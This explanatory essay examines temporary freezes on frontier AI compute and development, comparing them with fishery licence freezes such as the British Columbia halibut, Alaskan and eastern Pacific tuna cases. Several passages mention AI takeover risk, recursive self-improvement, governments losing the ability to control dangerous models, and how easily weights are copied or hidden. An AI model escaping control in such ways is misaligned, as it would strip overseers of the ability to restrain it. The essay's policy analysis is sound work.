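# Temporary freezes on frontier AI development and compute while permanent rules are written

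## What a temporary freeze is and the race it is meant to stop

A temporary freeze on frontier AI is a rule that holds a stated quantity or activity at its present level until a set date, until developers reach a milestone, or until a permanent rule replaces it. Frontier models are the AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Proposals for a freeze go back at least to 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories to pause giant AI experiments. The idea returned in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, each held back work on their most capable models.

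### How developers make a frontier model

A model begins as a very large network of simple numerical units, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes a mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. In post-training, developers train it further on selected examples, or reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones (reinforcement learning). They then combine it with other software for use inside the company or by customers. Running the finished model, which is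 called inference, also requires chips.

Compute means both the chips and the calculations they perform. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to complete a run of that size. A hundred thousand such chips would take under twelve days at full speed, though real clusters run well below that speed.

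Developers keep adding compute because more compute has so far produced better models. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) attributed recent rapid gains mostly to growing training resources and better algorithms. It projected that, if the trends continued, some models at the end of 2026 would be trained with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest models published in 2023, and that training methods would be 3 to 20 times more efficient. Effective compute, the product of the two, would then grow 120-fold to 2,000-fold in about three years.

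Pretraining no longer accounts for all of this demand for compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them. Research experiments also use a large share of compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown for an AI company in which 64% of compute goes to research and development that raises capability and 19% to serving customers.

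### A race to build capacity

In a capacity race, competitors each build more than is good for them as a group, because each fears losing its share. Suppose two companies divide a market worth $100 billion a year in proportion to the data centres they run, and each data centre costs $10 billion a year. With one apiece, each company earns $50 billion and keeps $40 billion. If one of them builds a second, it takes two thirds of the market and keeps about $46.7 billion, while its rival drops to $23.3 billion. The rival does better by building a second one too, which returns both to half the market, but each now keeps only $30 billion. Both would have preferred to stay at one data centre each, but a promise to do so would be shaky, because either company could earn an extra $6.7 billion by breaking it. A freeze that binds both would stop either from building the second data centre. In fisheries,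 the best-documented precedent, the same kind of race led competitors to build too many boats.

The example makes the case for a freeze look stronger than it is in one respect, because it assumes that the extra data centres produce nothing new. In AI, extra compute produces better models, which people pay for. Advocates of slowing down worry mainly that the race makes all the developers less cautious. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of November 2026, describes how the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards. On the same day as the essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the effect of his own company's restraint. In a passage quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he wrote that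 a delay of six weeks is "very substantial" when US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both companies have an interest in presenting their delays as sacrifices, but their complaint is consistent with the example's arithmetic, in which whoever slows down alone loses out.

Lawmakers need years to write permanent rules, and the race continues in the meantime. "Policy—and especially legislation—moves very slowly," Amodei wrote in a June 2026 essay, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). More than three years after the 2023 open letter, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was still offering "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". The interim report projected that the largest training runs would grow 40- to 100-fold over roughly the same three years.

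The drafting period can also make the race worse. A company that expects a limit on new data centres next year has a reason to build them this year. It has a second reason if it suspects that the final law will base each firm's permissions on what the firm already owns.

Delay also makes AI harder to control. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that once catastrophically dangerous models exist, a government has to find and monitor even small clusters of chips capable of running them. Preventing their training would be far easier. The United States has no settled procedure for halting a deployment. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the federal executive order on frontier AI leaves open who may order a halt, and declines to authorise mandatory clearance before release.

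The opposite danger is acting too soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. A freeze only partly resolves this dilemma. It pauses development while evidence comes in, but it is itself an early intervention based on limited evidence. Its main advantage over an early permanent law is that it expires.

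### How a freeze differs from a ban, a cap, a slower pace and a licence

A freeze on AI chips keeps each developer at its present holding until the freeze ends. A permanent ban has no end date, and it usually forbids an activity outright. The same prohibition can be a freeze or a ban, depending on whether it has an expiry date. For example, *The Closing Window* considers a regime in which states prohibit all training runs above a compute threshold, which would be a freeze if the prohibition were set to expire.

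A cap that allows trading also keeps the total at a million chips, but developers can buy each other's allowances, so the chips tend to go to whoever values them most. This kind of cap can last indefinitely, and it doesn't stop one company from ending up with most of the chips.

A slower permitted pace lets the total keep growing, but less quickly. Most of the industry's own proposals take this approach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Larsen and Dean's plan would also slow the pace, by limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year.

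A licence system doesn't cap the total. Anyone who passes the test may proceed, so the country could have two million chips next year if the applicants met the standard. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes pre-approvals and release gates that depend on the amount of compute, and Amodei's call for mandatory testing with a government power to block is similar. A very strict licence system is close to a freeze, because if the regulator requires a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build, every applicant fails and development above the licensing threshold stops.

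Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, does not want to lose the benefits, and believes companies can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that the worry about authoritarian states seems to concern an American pause that China does not join, and that Amodei should say whether he would want one that included everybody. The question is fair because Anthropic has already said that a pause should be available. Channels TV reported that in June 2026 the company wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", under rules that companies in several countries could verify. Wanting that option is consistent with opposing a pause now, but Amodei's essay does not make clear what would change his mind about a pause that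 rivals did join.

The word "moratorium" can cause confusion because the ten-year moratorium that the US Congress considered in 2025, and that Reason's *A 10-Year Pause on State AI Laws Is the Smart Move* defended, would have frozen state regulation of AI, not AI development.

### Five things a freeze can hold still

A freeze on entry bars new developers and lets existing ones continue operating. It keeps the number of developers from growing, which makes later agreement easier, but the existing developers can still race each other as hard as before.

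A freeze on building compute stops new chips or new data centres. Some US bills of 2026 target new data centres. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a worldwide moratorium on producing AI chips, on the grounds that the hardware for dangerous AI may not exist yet. Existing chips keep running under such a freeze, and methods keep improving. If governments had frozen the largest training runs at their 2023 size, the interim report's projection of efficiency implies that effective compute would still have risen 3- to 20-fold by the end of 2026. The increase would probably have been smaller if the freeze had also covered chips for experiments, because finding better methods takes compute too.

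Governments can instead let companies build but forbid training runs above a certain number of FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out a "Compute Pause Button" of this type. A FLOP limit is attractive because it is a number and because frontier pretraining is hard to do with few chips. But the limit becomes less effective as methods improve, so the regime in *The Closing Window* also restricts research that would get more capability out of the permitted compute. A limit on pretraining alone would also miss the gains that now come from post-training and longer inference.

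A freeze on capability levels directly targets what people fear, because it bars any model from exceeding a given ability, regardless of how much compute went into it. Under OpenAI's version, the ceiling would rise in steps, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before each one. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that Amodei considered limiting compute for capability research but preferred blocking models that reach a given ability without matching safeguards. Capability is hard to measure, however. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text, used alongside other evaluations. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the score is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such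 as step-by-step reasoning. The omission matters because much recent progress has come from those techniques.

The newest candidate for a freeze is the use of AI to build AI. Models now write code and run experiments for their successors. In the extreme case, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement, each generation builds the next without human involvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone. Such a wait is a short freeze that restarts with every new model. The company can still use older models for this research, so how much the wait slows it depends on how much better the new model is at research than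 the last one.

### What a freeze is for

People who favour a freeze want it for three different purposes, and a freeze that serves one may do nothing for another.

A freeze meant to stop the race succeeds if developers stop adding capacity because they trust their rivals to stop too. An inspector could judge this during the freeze from chips, construction and spending. The freeze would fail if companies followed the rule's wording but spent the same money on whatever it left out.

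A freeze meant to buy time for rules succeeds only if a permanent regime is in force before the freeze lapses and governments can still enforce that regime. A freeze that held perfectly for a year while the legislature did nothing would stop the race but fail to achieve this aim. Larsen and Dean think that the year their plan would gain is most likely too little time to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should spend it setting up something more durable.

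A freeze meant to buy time for safety research succeeds if safeguards gain on capabilities. Amodei argues in his September essay that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He thinks that an extra year or two now, spent on alignment (getting models to pursue what their developents intend), could greatly reduce the risk. But the same argument weighs against a very broad freeze, because a rule that switched everything off would deprive safety researchers of the capable models they study and the chips they need to study them. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists what Amodei wants done with the time: better operational security and monitoring, alignment, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and testing.

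How long a freeze needs to last depends on its aim. Six weeks may be enough to better protect a model's weights, but Congress will not pass a frontier AI statute in that time.

### The order of the choices

The aim therefore comes first, because it determines what the designer should freeze. That in turn determines what inspectors have to count, whether that is companies, buildings, FLOP, test scores or the jobs running on a cluster. Next, the designer decides who the rule covers and from what date. A careless announcement at this stage can set off the rush to build that the freeze was supposed to prevent. The designer then has to bring in rival companies and rival states, find a way to check compliance, and set penalties heavy enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. The last choice is how the freeze ends, but this has to be in the text from the first day, because companies will spend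 the whole freeze preparing for whatever they expect to follow it.

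## What happened when fisheries froze boats and licences

Fishery managers have been freezing fleets for more than forty years, often because competition for fish was getting worse before permanent rules were ready. Some freezes kept newcomers out until better rules were in place. Under others, fishers already in the fleet kept competing by using bigger holds and faster gear.

### Why an open fishery loses its profit

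The economic explanation of the race goes back to Gordon (1954). In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, he traced most of what people call overexploitation to the fact that the sea's resources "yield no economic rent". Rent is the income left after a boat has covered all its costs, including a normal return for its owner. The owner of a good field can collect rent by keeping others off it, but nobody owns a fish until it is caught, so anyone who sees a profit can start fishing. Boats keep arriving until the average revenue from a unit of fishing effort falls to its cost.

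Suppose each boat in a bay catches 100 tonnes of fish a year, less one tonne for every boat in the fleet, because more boats leave fewer fish for each. Fish sell for $1,000 a tonne and a boat costs $20,000 a year to run. With 40 boats, each catches 60 tonnes and makes a profit of $40,000, so the fleet makes $1.6 million, the most it can make. A 41st boat would still make $39,000, so somebody launches it. It also reduces the catch of each of the other 40 boats by a tonne, which costs their owners $40,000 in total, but the new boat's owner doesn't bear that loss. Boats stop arriving at 80, when each catches 20 tonnes and only just covers its costs. The fleet then lands 1,600 tonnes, compared with 2,400 tonnes when it had half as many boats.

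Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" (1968) is a better-known account of the same problem. Karpoff (2021) calls it conceptually flawed, because Hardin blamed free choice in a world of limited capacity and so leaned towards coercive rules, whereas Gordon and the economists who followed him looked to property rights. The disagreement matters for designing a freeze, because a ban on new boats should solve the problem if there are simply too many boats, but if the cause is that fish belong to whoever lands them first, the existing boats will keep racing to catch them.

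### What a freeze on boats leaves free

A fleet's power to catch fish is roughly a product:

*capacity = number of boats × equipment per boat × efficiency*

Equipment means engines, holds, nets and hooks. Efficiency is how much a crew catches with a given amount of equipment, and it rises with skill and better ways of finding fish. The distinction isn't sharp, since sonar is equipment too, but regulators who count engines and holds rarely count electronics.

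A freeze on licences fixes only the number of boats, so owners put their money into whatever it doesn't control, which is called input stuffing. Suppose the government closes the bay in the example at 40 boats, each clearing $40,000. One owner fits gear that adds a quarter to the boat's fishing power, at a cost of $5,000 a year. The boat's catch rises from 60 tonnes to almost 75, and the owner is nearly $10,000 better off. When all 40 owners do the same, each catches 62.5 tonnes and clears $37,500, down from $40,000. But no owner gains by removing the gear alone, and most still gain by adding more. If every boat doubles its original power, the fleet fishes like 80 boats and makes no profit. If each owner adds power only while it raises their own profit, the fleet stops just short of that, at the equivalent of about 78 boats.

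The world's average fishing vessel had about 2.7 times as much engine power in 2015 as in 1950. *Evolution of global marine fishing fleets and the response of fished resources* (Rousseau, Watson and colleagues, 2019), as reported by Saving Seafood (2019), estimates that the number of vessels rose from 1.7 million to 3.7 million over that period, while their total engine power rose from 25 to 145 gigawatts. Much of the added power came from boats that had no motor in 1950, and most of the world's fleets were under no freeze, so these figures don't measure how much equipment owners added in response to freezes. They do show how much growth a count of boats can miss. In most countries, the catch for a given amount of effort fell to a fifth of its 1950 level.

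Efficiency grows more slowly but almost never stops. In 2019, Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly of the Sea Around Us project reviewed more than 50 studies and found that devices such as GPS, fish finders and echo-sounders had raised vessels' catching power by an average of 2% a year, SeafoodSource reported. At that rate, a fleet's catching power doubles in 35 years. Managers usually ignore this "technological creep" when they set fishing days, according to the University of British Columbia's announcement. To hold catching power steady, they would have to retire about one boat in fifty every year. Growth of 2% a year matters little during a freeze of two or three years, but managers need to account for it if the freeze lasts for decades.

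### Halibut in British Columbia

In 1979 Canada froze the number of halibut licences on its Pacific coast, and 435 vessels qualified for one. An international commission limited the total catch each year, and managers closed the season when the fleet reached the limit. The season still became much shorter. Sporer reports in *Initial Allocation of Transferable Fishing Quotas in Canada's Pacific Marine Fisheries* that the fleet took 65 days to catch 5.7 million pounds in 1980 and six days to catch 8.5 million pounds in 1990.

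The catch per day had therefore grown about sixteenfold. Between 300 and 435 boats were active each year, so extra boats could explain no more than a 1.45-fold rise, and the remaining factor of about eleven must have had other causes. Sporer attributes much of it to better gear, such as snap-on hooks that crews could attach quickly and machines that baited them automatically. But halibut were also more plentiful by the early 1990s, and crews in a six-day season are under pressure to fish all at once and as hard as they can, whereas boats in a 65-day season can come and go. The factor of eleven therefore probably overstates how much the boats had improved, though even half of it would be far more than 2% a year.

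The catch limit didn't fully protect the fish either, because the fleet exceeded it in every season from 1979 to 1990 except 1980. In 1990 an average day's fishing brought in a sixth of the year's catch, so closing the season one day late would have been a serious mistake. Crews fished in dangerous conditions and wasted large amounts of other species caught on their lines. They also landed all their halibut at the same time, which drove down the price.

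The freeze may even have increased the number of boats competing for halibut at first. Wild Pacific Halibut's *Deeper Dive*, an industry page, puts the fleet at fewer than 100 vessels before 1979. If that is right, the government set the cap at more than four times the number of vessels then fishing, presumably because many owners who weren't fishing could show some claim to a licence.

The race ended when individual quotas gave each vessel a fixed percentage of the annual limit. In 1989 a small group of licence holders asked Fisheries and Oceans Canada to help them design the quotas. The department surveyed all 435 holders. Of the 82% who replied, 77% supported the idea. In January 1990 an advisory board spent four days deciding how to divide the fish, at one point considering 17 proposals, including equal shares and an auction. It settled on a formula that based 70% of each vessel's quota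 on its best recent catch and 30% on its length. Only one of the 18 licence-holder representatives opposed it. Sixty-three holders appealed for a bigger share, and the minister accepted 30 of the appeals. The department began the scheme in 1991 as a two-year trial.

With a guaranteed share, an owner gained nothing by getting to the fish first. By 1999 the season lasted nine months, and crews could choose to land fresh fish when prices were good. The catch stayed below the limit every year until 1999, when the fleet exceeded it by 0.9%. The fleet also began to shrink. From 1993 the department let holders temporarily transfer quota, up to four half-shares per boat, and some owners fished several quotas from one boat and left the other boats tied up.

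Quota holders paid for independent monitors to weigh every landing at the dock, and by the time Sporer wrote they were paying the department almost C$2.3 million a year. The whole fishery had once brought in C$4,350 in licence fees. In December 1992, 91% of the quota holders who voted wanted to keep the system. But crew members had no vote, and the number of people employed in catching halibut fell from about 1,600 to 950. Critics complained that the quotas had privatised a public resource, and many coastal communities wanted some of the fish set aside for them.

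Defenders of freezes can fairly give the 1979 freeze some credit for the eventual agreement to divide the catch. It produced a closed list of 435 names, and the people on it could be surveyed, represented on a board and asked to vote. Dividing the catch would have been much harder with boats still joining every season, because each newcomer would have wanted a share. The freeze failed to stop the race for fish, but it made possible the agreement reached twelve years later.

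### Unused licences and the Alaskan moratorium

About 365 boats fished in an average year between 1980 and 1991, so roughly 70 of the 435 Canadian licences went unused. Owners of these latent licences return when fishing becomes profitable because the stock has recovered or the price has risen, which is the worst time for a manager. If the active boats fish less for a few years, the boats that stayed in harbour may get the benefit.

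The managers of the fisheries off Alaska had this problem on a much larger scale. About 15,700 vessels had fished there at some point since 1978, and any of them could have come back. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Development of the IFQ Program* (1997) traces nearly two decades of attempts to limit access to these fisheries. In January 1996 the federal government finally imposed a moratorium on new vessels fishing for Bering Sea crab or for groundfish, which are cod, pollock and other species that live near the seabed. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Vessel Moratorium for Groundfish*, its purpose was to curb the growth of capacity and keep the industry stable while officials developed permanent measures such as a licence programme.

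The moratorium worked as a stopgap until the permanent rules took effect. NOAA Fisheries approved the licence programme in September 1997, but boats couldn't begin fishing under it until 1 January 2000. The moratorium was due to expire at the end of 1998, which would have left the fishery open for a year, just when every owner knew that entry was about to be closed permanently. The government extended it by twelve months, and the licences took over the day after it ended. The permanent rule took effect more than two years after it was approved, so a freeze that expires on the date of approval can end far too early.

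The new licences also restricted the size of vessels and how they operated, which prevented some of the added fishing power per boat that the Canadian rules had allowed. They did not resolve the problem of unused licences. A later federal rule, *Fishery conservation and management*, tightened access to cod in the Bering Sea because managers thought the fishery needed protection from fishermen with little or no history in it. This concern had grown after officials divided part of the cod catch among different types of gear, which left each group with a smaller share to protect. Managers of several Alaskan fisheries later adopted quotas and cooperatives because limiting licences had still left too many boats competing for the catch.

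Managers proposed much stricter limits for Alaska's smaller scallop fishery. As a federal moratorium on new vessels neared its end in June 2000, they already considered the fishery to have too much capital invested in it. NOAA's *Amendment 4 to the Fishery Management Plan for the Scallop Fishery* proposed replacing the moratorium with a system of nine licences. To qualify, the holder of a moratorium permit generally had to have landed scallops in each of two calendar years between January 1996 and October 1998. Holders who had not used their permits would get no licence. This is the simplest way to eliminate latent licences, though it is easier to apply to a handful of boats than to thousands.

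### Tuna in the eastern Pacific

The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), which governments set up to manage tuna across the eastern Pacific, has run a much longer freeze. It applies to the purse-seine fleet, ships that surround a school of tuna with a net and then draw the bottom closed. The commission measures the fleet by well volume, the space in the refrigerated tanks that hold the fish. Well volume is a better measure than the number of ships because it covers the first term of the capacity formula and part of the second.

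According to IATTC's *Implementation and Proposed Modification of the June 2002 Resolution on Fleet Capacity* (2004), members needed more than four years of difficult negotiations to agree on the freeze. In 2000 they had set a target capacity of 158,000 cubic metres, but the fleet grew from about 165,000 cubic metres in 1998 to almost 200,000 in 2002, so it was already a quarter over the target when the freeze took effect. The fleet had grown even faster in the four years before 1998, as ships took up a new way of fishing around floating objects, so owners rushing to build before the deadline may not have been the main cause of the later growth.

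The commission's members could not agree on a limit for each country, so they closed the list of ships instead. A government could add a ship to the register only if it had enough spare capacity to cover it, usually from a ship it had removed. It could also keep the rights of a ship that had left or sunk and use them years later. Five Latin American countries received exemptions that let them add new capacity.

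The freeze seemed to work for nine years. IATTC's *Review of Procedures Related to the Implementation of Resolution C-02-03* (2011), which says the resolution's "essential purpose" was "to freeze capacity", found slightly less active capacity in 2011 than in 2002. But governments also held a large stock of unused rights. The table combines those figures with the June 2026 count from IATTC's *Utilization of Vessel Capacity* (2026).

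| Cubic metres of well volume | June 2002 | April 2011 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active ships | 218,482 | 213,421 | 290,570 |
| Unused rights and inactive or sunk ships | 54,985 | 73,365 | 12,293 |
| Total | 273,467 | 286,786 | 302,863 |

Between 2011 and 2026 total capacity rose by less than 6%, but the capacity of active ships rose by 36%. About four fifths of that increase came from latent capacity being put into use. US boats returned especially quickly, from no purse seiners fishing in the area in 2013 to 27 in 2016, although the United States was not among the countries with an exemption for new ships. Counting only the ships at sea in 2011 would have missed this potential for growth under the freeze.

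The average ship also grew by a quarter between 2002 and 2025. The number of purse seiners fishing in the area rose by less than 6%, from 218 to 230, but their combined well volume rose by 32%. A freeze based only on the number of ships would have missed most of that increase in capacity.

Even well volume was hard to track. In 2011 the staff listed five vessels that were fishing without being on the register and three more that had enlarged their tanks in breach of the resolution, one of them from 592 to 917 cubic metres. Other owners sealed off some of their tanks to fit a large ship within a smaller allowance. The commission eventually decided to treat the volumes on the register on 1 January 2017 as confirmed, whether or not anybody had measured them. These unmeasured figures now account for more than a third of the fleet, and some bear no realistic relation to what the ship can carry.

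The exemptions for developing countries totalled 20,420 cubic metres until the commission gave Peru another 5,000, raising the total to 25,420. Peru was supposed to use the extra capacity only in its own waters, but the commission dropped that condition three years later. By 2011 the five countries had used about half of the original allowance, and by 2026 only 457 cubic metres of the enlarged allowance were left. There was a decent case for the exemptions, because a freeze based on past fishing favours whoever built boats first, and coastal countries without a large fleet could reasonably object to being shut out of the tuna off their own shores. Without some concession, they might well not have signed.

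But each concession encouraged the next request. In 2014 the members drew up a list of claims that was meant to be final, but they never agreed to close it. The claims still pending in 2026 totalled almost 76,000 cubic metres. They include 12,500 for Vanuatu, which wants back capacity that went to another flag, and 5,000 for Bolivia, which cited the special needs of a developing landlocked country. If the commission granted every request, potential capacity would reach 378,400 cubic metres, according to the report of IATTC's *26th Meeting of the Permanent Working Group on Fleet Capacity*.

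The commission's own staff conclude that the scheme prevented uncontrolled growth but never reached its target. The fleet's capacity grew by about 6.5% a year between 1994 and 2002, and by about 1.2% a year between 2002 and 2025. The freeze probably explains part of this slowdown, but growth might have slowed anyway as the new style of fishing matured. In 2025 the fleet was 67% above the target.

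Missing the target did less harm to the fish than that figure suggests. Maunder and Aires-da-Silva (2026), in *Evaluation of Potential Fleet Capacity Increases at the IATTC*, report that all three main tuna species are healthy. They call the 158,000 figure outdated because it came largely from analyses of yellowfin tuna, while today's fleet also catches large amounts of skipjack. Under the stricter of their two standards, the fleet is close to the right size for the stock that needs the most protection, though they estimate about a 50% chance that it is already too large.

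The freeze did not keep the tuna healthy on its own. The commission also shuts the fishery for part of each year, and it lengthens the closure when the fleet grows:

*new fishing days = old fishing days × (old capacity ÷ new capacity)*

Maunder and Aires-da-Silva start from a fleet capacity of 272,786 cubic metres and a closure of 64 days, which leaves 301 days for fishing. Adding 20,000 cubic metres would cut that to about 280 days, so every ship would spend another three weeks in port. Granting all the pending claims would remove 66 fishing days. As in the halibut fishery, though less severely, added capacity would shorten the season.

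After a building boom in the 1960s and 1970s, the commission had to close its yellowfin area for three or four months a year. Many operators could not make a profit under those closures, and a large part of the fleet moved to the western Pacific. Capacity in the east fell by more than a quarter, but many of the ships were still fishing. Maunder and Aires-da-Silva warn that extra capacity is much harder to reverse than a change in the closure, since removing it may require a government to buy ships back.

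### A freeze before there was a fleet

In the central Arctic Ocean, by contrast, governments acted before any commercial fleet had moved in. Retreating ice had made fishing there conceivable. In 2018 nine states, including the United States, Russia and China, and the European Union signed an agreement to keep commercial fishing out of the high seas around the North Pole for an initial 16 years while scientists study what lives there. It came into force in 2021.

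The signatories gave up little by agreeing. There were no catch histories to argue over and no boats to leave idle, and no one was lobbying to protect an investment because nobody had invested in Arctic fishing. The agreement is good evidence that rivals can agree to a freeze early, but so far it is only weak evidence that they would keep to it if the fish turned out to be valuable.

### Why some freezes did better than others

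The halibut fishery gives the cleanest comparison because the owners stayed the same between 1990 and 1991, their boats and gear were much the same, and the licences were still frozen. A faster boat had let its owner catch more fish, but under the new rule it only let the owner finish sooner. In the tuna fishery, the commission limited the whole fleet's capacity and fishing days for years, yet bigeye remained the species that needed the strictest protection. Pressure on young bigeye fell substantially after the commission introduced a threshold for each vessel's bigeye catch. In both fisheries, limiting each participant's catch was the measure that worked.

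A freeze on boats can still be useful, but only to keep newcomers out while a rule about the catch is being written. It does this well only if somebody is working on that rule. The Alaskan moratorium had an expiry date and a named successor, and when it was due to expire before the successor was ready, officials noticed the gap and closed it. Canada's halibut freeze had no expiry date or named successor. By the time the owners asked for something better in 1989, a decade of racing for fish had cut their season to almost nothing.

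The number of rights that managers hand out at the start matters as much as what they do later. The halibut and tuna freezes were easier to accept because owners with weak claims got licences and governments kept the rights to ships that had sunk. The problem came later and was easy to miss, since an idle licence adds no fishing until its owner decides to use it. The scallop managers counted recent landings instead, which disappoints people immediately and in public. A designer who wants to avoid that dispute at the start could at least make unused rights expire after a year or two, before their holders have built anything to use them with.

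## How compute and knowledge differ from fishing boats

The freeze on halibut licences did little more than fix who would later divide the catch. Whether a freeze on AI could do even that depends on how closely AI developers' resources resemble a fishing fleet. Their chips are similar to boats in many ways, but they also rely on knowledge, which is very different. Knowledge here means both training methods and trained models, since a finished model is a file of weights.

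### Counting, copying and scrapping

| | Fishing boat | AI chip | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Easy in harbour | Easy at the factory or in a large data centre | Methods have no natural unit |
| Copying | A second boat costs about as much as the first | A second chip costs about as much as the first | Almost free |
| Moving | Takes weeks to reach another ocean | Travels by air, but needs power and cooling on arrival | Takes minutes or hours |
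| Hiding | Hard for a large ship that has to land fish | Easy for one chip, hard for a hundred thousand | Easy |
| Scrapping or buying back | Possible | Possible | The seller still has it |
| Wearing out | After decades | After several years | Never, though it goes out of date |
| Use by one party | Keeps others from using it | Keeps others from using it | Leaves it free for everyone else |

In some ways chips are easier to freeze than boats. Shipyards all over the world can build fishing boats, but only a few companies design leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. Chips are also expensive enough that their sales can be traced through invoices. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that compute is a large part of a frontier laboratory's costs.

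The short life of chips would be only a small advantage in a short freeze, although a longer ban on new chips would shrink the stock without anyone having to scrap anything. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, about 70% of the stock is less than a year old at any time, so most of it would outlast an 18-month freeze. Owners also tend to retire chips because newer ones do more for the money, and a freeze on new chips would remove that reason.

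Knowledge is much harder to control. Halibut boats have to land their catch at a dock, where monitors can weigh it, but a training run produces only a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Whoever copies the file still needs chips to run it, so inspectors can keep some control over copied models by counting chips. Counting chips gives them less control over methods, because an engineer can remember a method and take it to the next job.

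Methods spread between developers. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued inventions used in two leading open models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Only five of the 17 he listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, and he suspects even this share is too high because developers tend to cite their own colleagues.

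Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training a smaller model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review, gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities while using about 3% of the training compute.

A government can shrink a fishing fleet by buying boats and scrapping them, but if it bought a training method, the seller would still know how to use it. US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so secrecy evidently does not keep a method from rivals for long.

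### What recovers during a freeze

If managers close a depleted fishery for five years and do nothing else, there will usually be more fish when they reopen it, because the remaining fish breed. Nothing in AI recovers by itself in this way during a freeze, and a dangerous model is no safer after a year of waiting. A freeze on AI is useful only if somebody writes rules or improves safeguards in the meantime.

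Suppose researchers need three years to find a reliable way to monitor a certain kind of model, and developers will build that model in two. An 18-month freeze that completely stopped the developers would delay the model to three and a half years from now, six months after the monitoring method was ready. If the freeze also stopped the safety researchers, the method would still come a year after the model.

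The developers might also make progress during the freeze, even if it held for its full term. If they worked at half their usual pace, they would finish the model after two years and nine months, three months before the monitor was ready.

AI also has no equivalent of a safe total catch. To set halibut quotas, managers needed to know how many pounds the fleet could safely take, which biologists could estimate from the stock. Nobody can estimate a safe quantity of AI training in that way. A government could cap total FLOP and give each company a percentage, but the cap would be a political choice. Unlike a limit in pounds of halibut, it would also change in meaning every year, because 10²⁶ FLOP produces a better model next year than it does now.

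Capability can't be divided into shares, because one company's progress leaves no less for the others. A limit on capability is therefore a ceiling that every developer may reach, like the rising ceilings OpenAI has proposed. Such a limit could stop companies from going too far, but it wouldn't settle who gets there first. Being first is much of what they are racing for, and it can't be split between two companies the way a fishery manager can split a catch between two owners.

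### Effective compute over 18 months

The AI counterpart of the formula for a fleet's capacity is:

*effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency*

If a new method lets a developer train an equally good model with a third of the compute, the developer's chips can do the work of three times as many chips using the old method. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) presents an early version of this idea. It cites a 2013 survey of problems such as chess and Go, in which better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. In AI, "algorithmic efficiency" usually includes gains from better training data.

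Suppose a freeze holds compute fixed for 18 months while efficiency keeps growing. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute rises 5.2-fold (3^1.5) during the freeze. If it grows sixfold each year, effective compute rises 14.7-fold. Over the same 18 months, a fishing fleet's catching power would rise only about 3% at the 2% a year that researchers have found on average, or about 4% at 2.6% a year. At 2% a year, the fleet would need about 83 years to match the 5.2-fold rise.

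The freeze would still prevent a lot of growth. Without it, 18 months of growth at 3.3× a year would give developers six times as many chips. Combined with efficiency growth of 3× a year, that would raise effective compute about 31-fold, or about five doublings. With the freeze, efficiency growth alone would produce about two and a half doublings. A freeze on boats can keep a fleet nearly constant for several years, but a freeze on chips would leave effective compute doubling at roughly half its previous rate from the first month.

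### Where the growth rates come from

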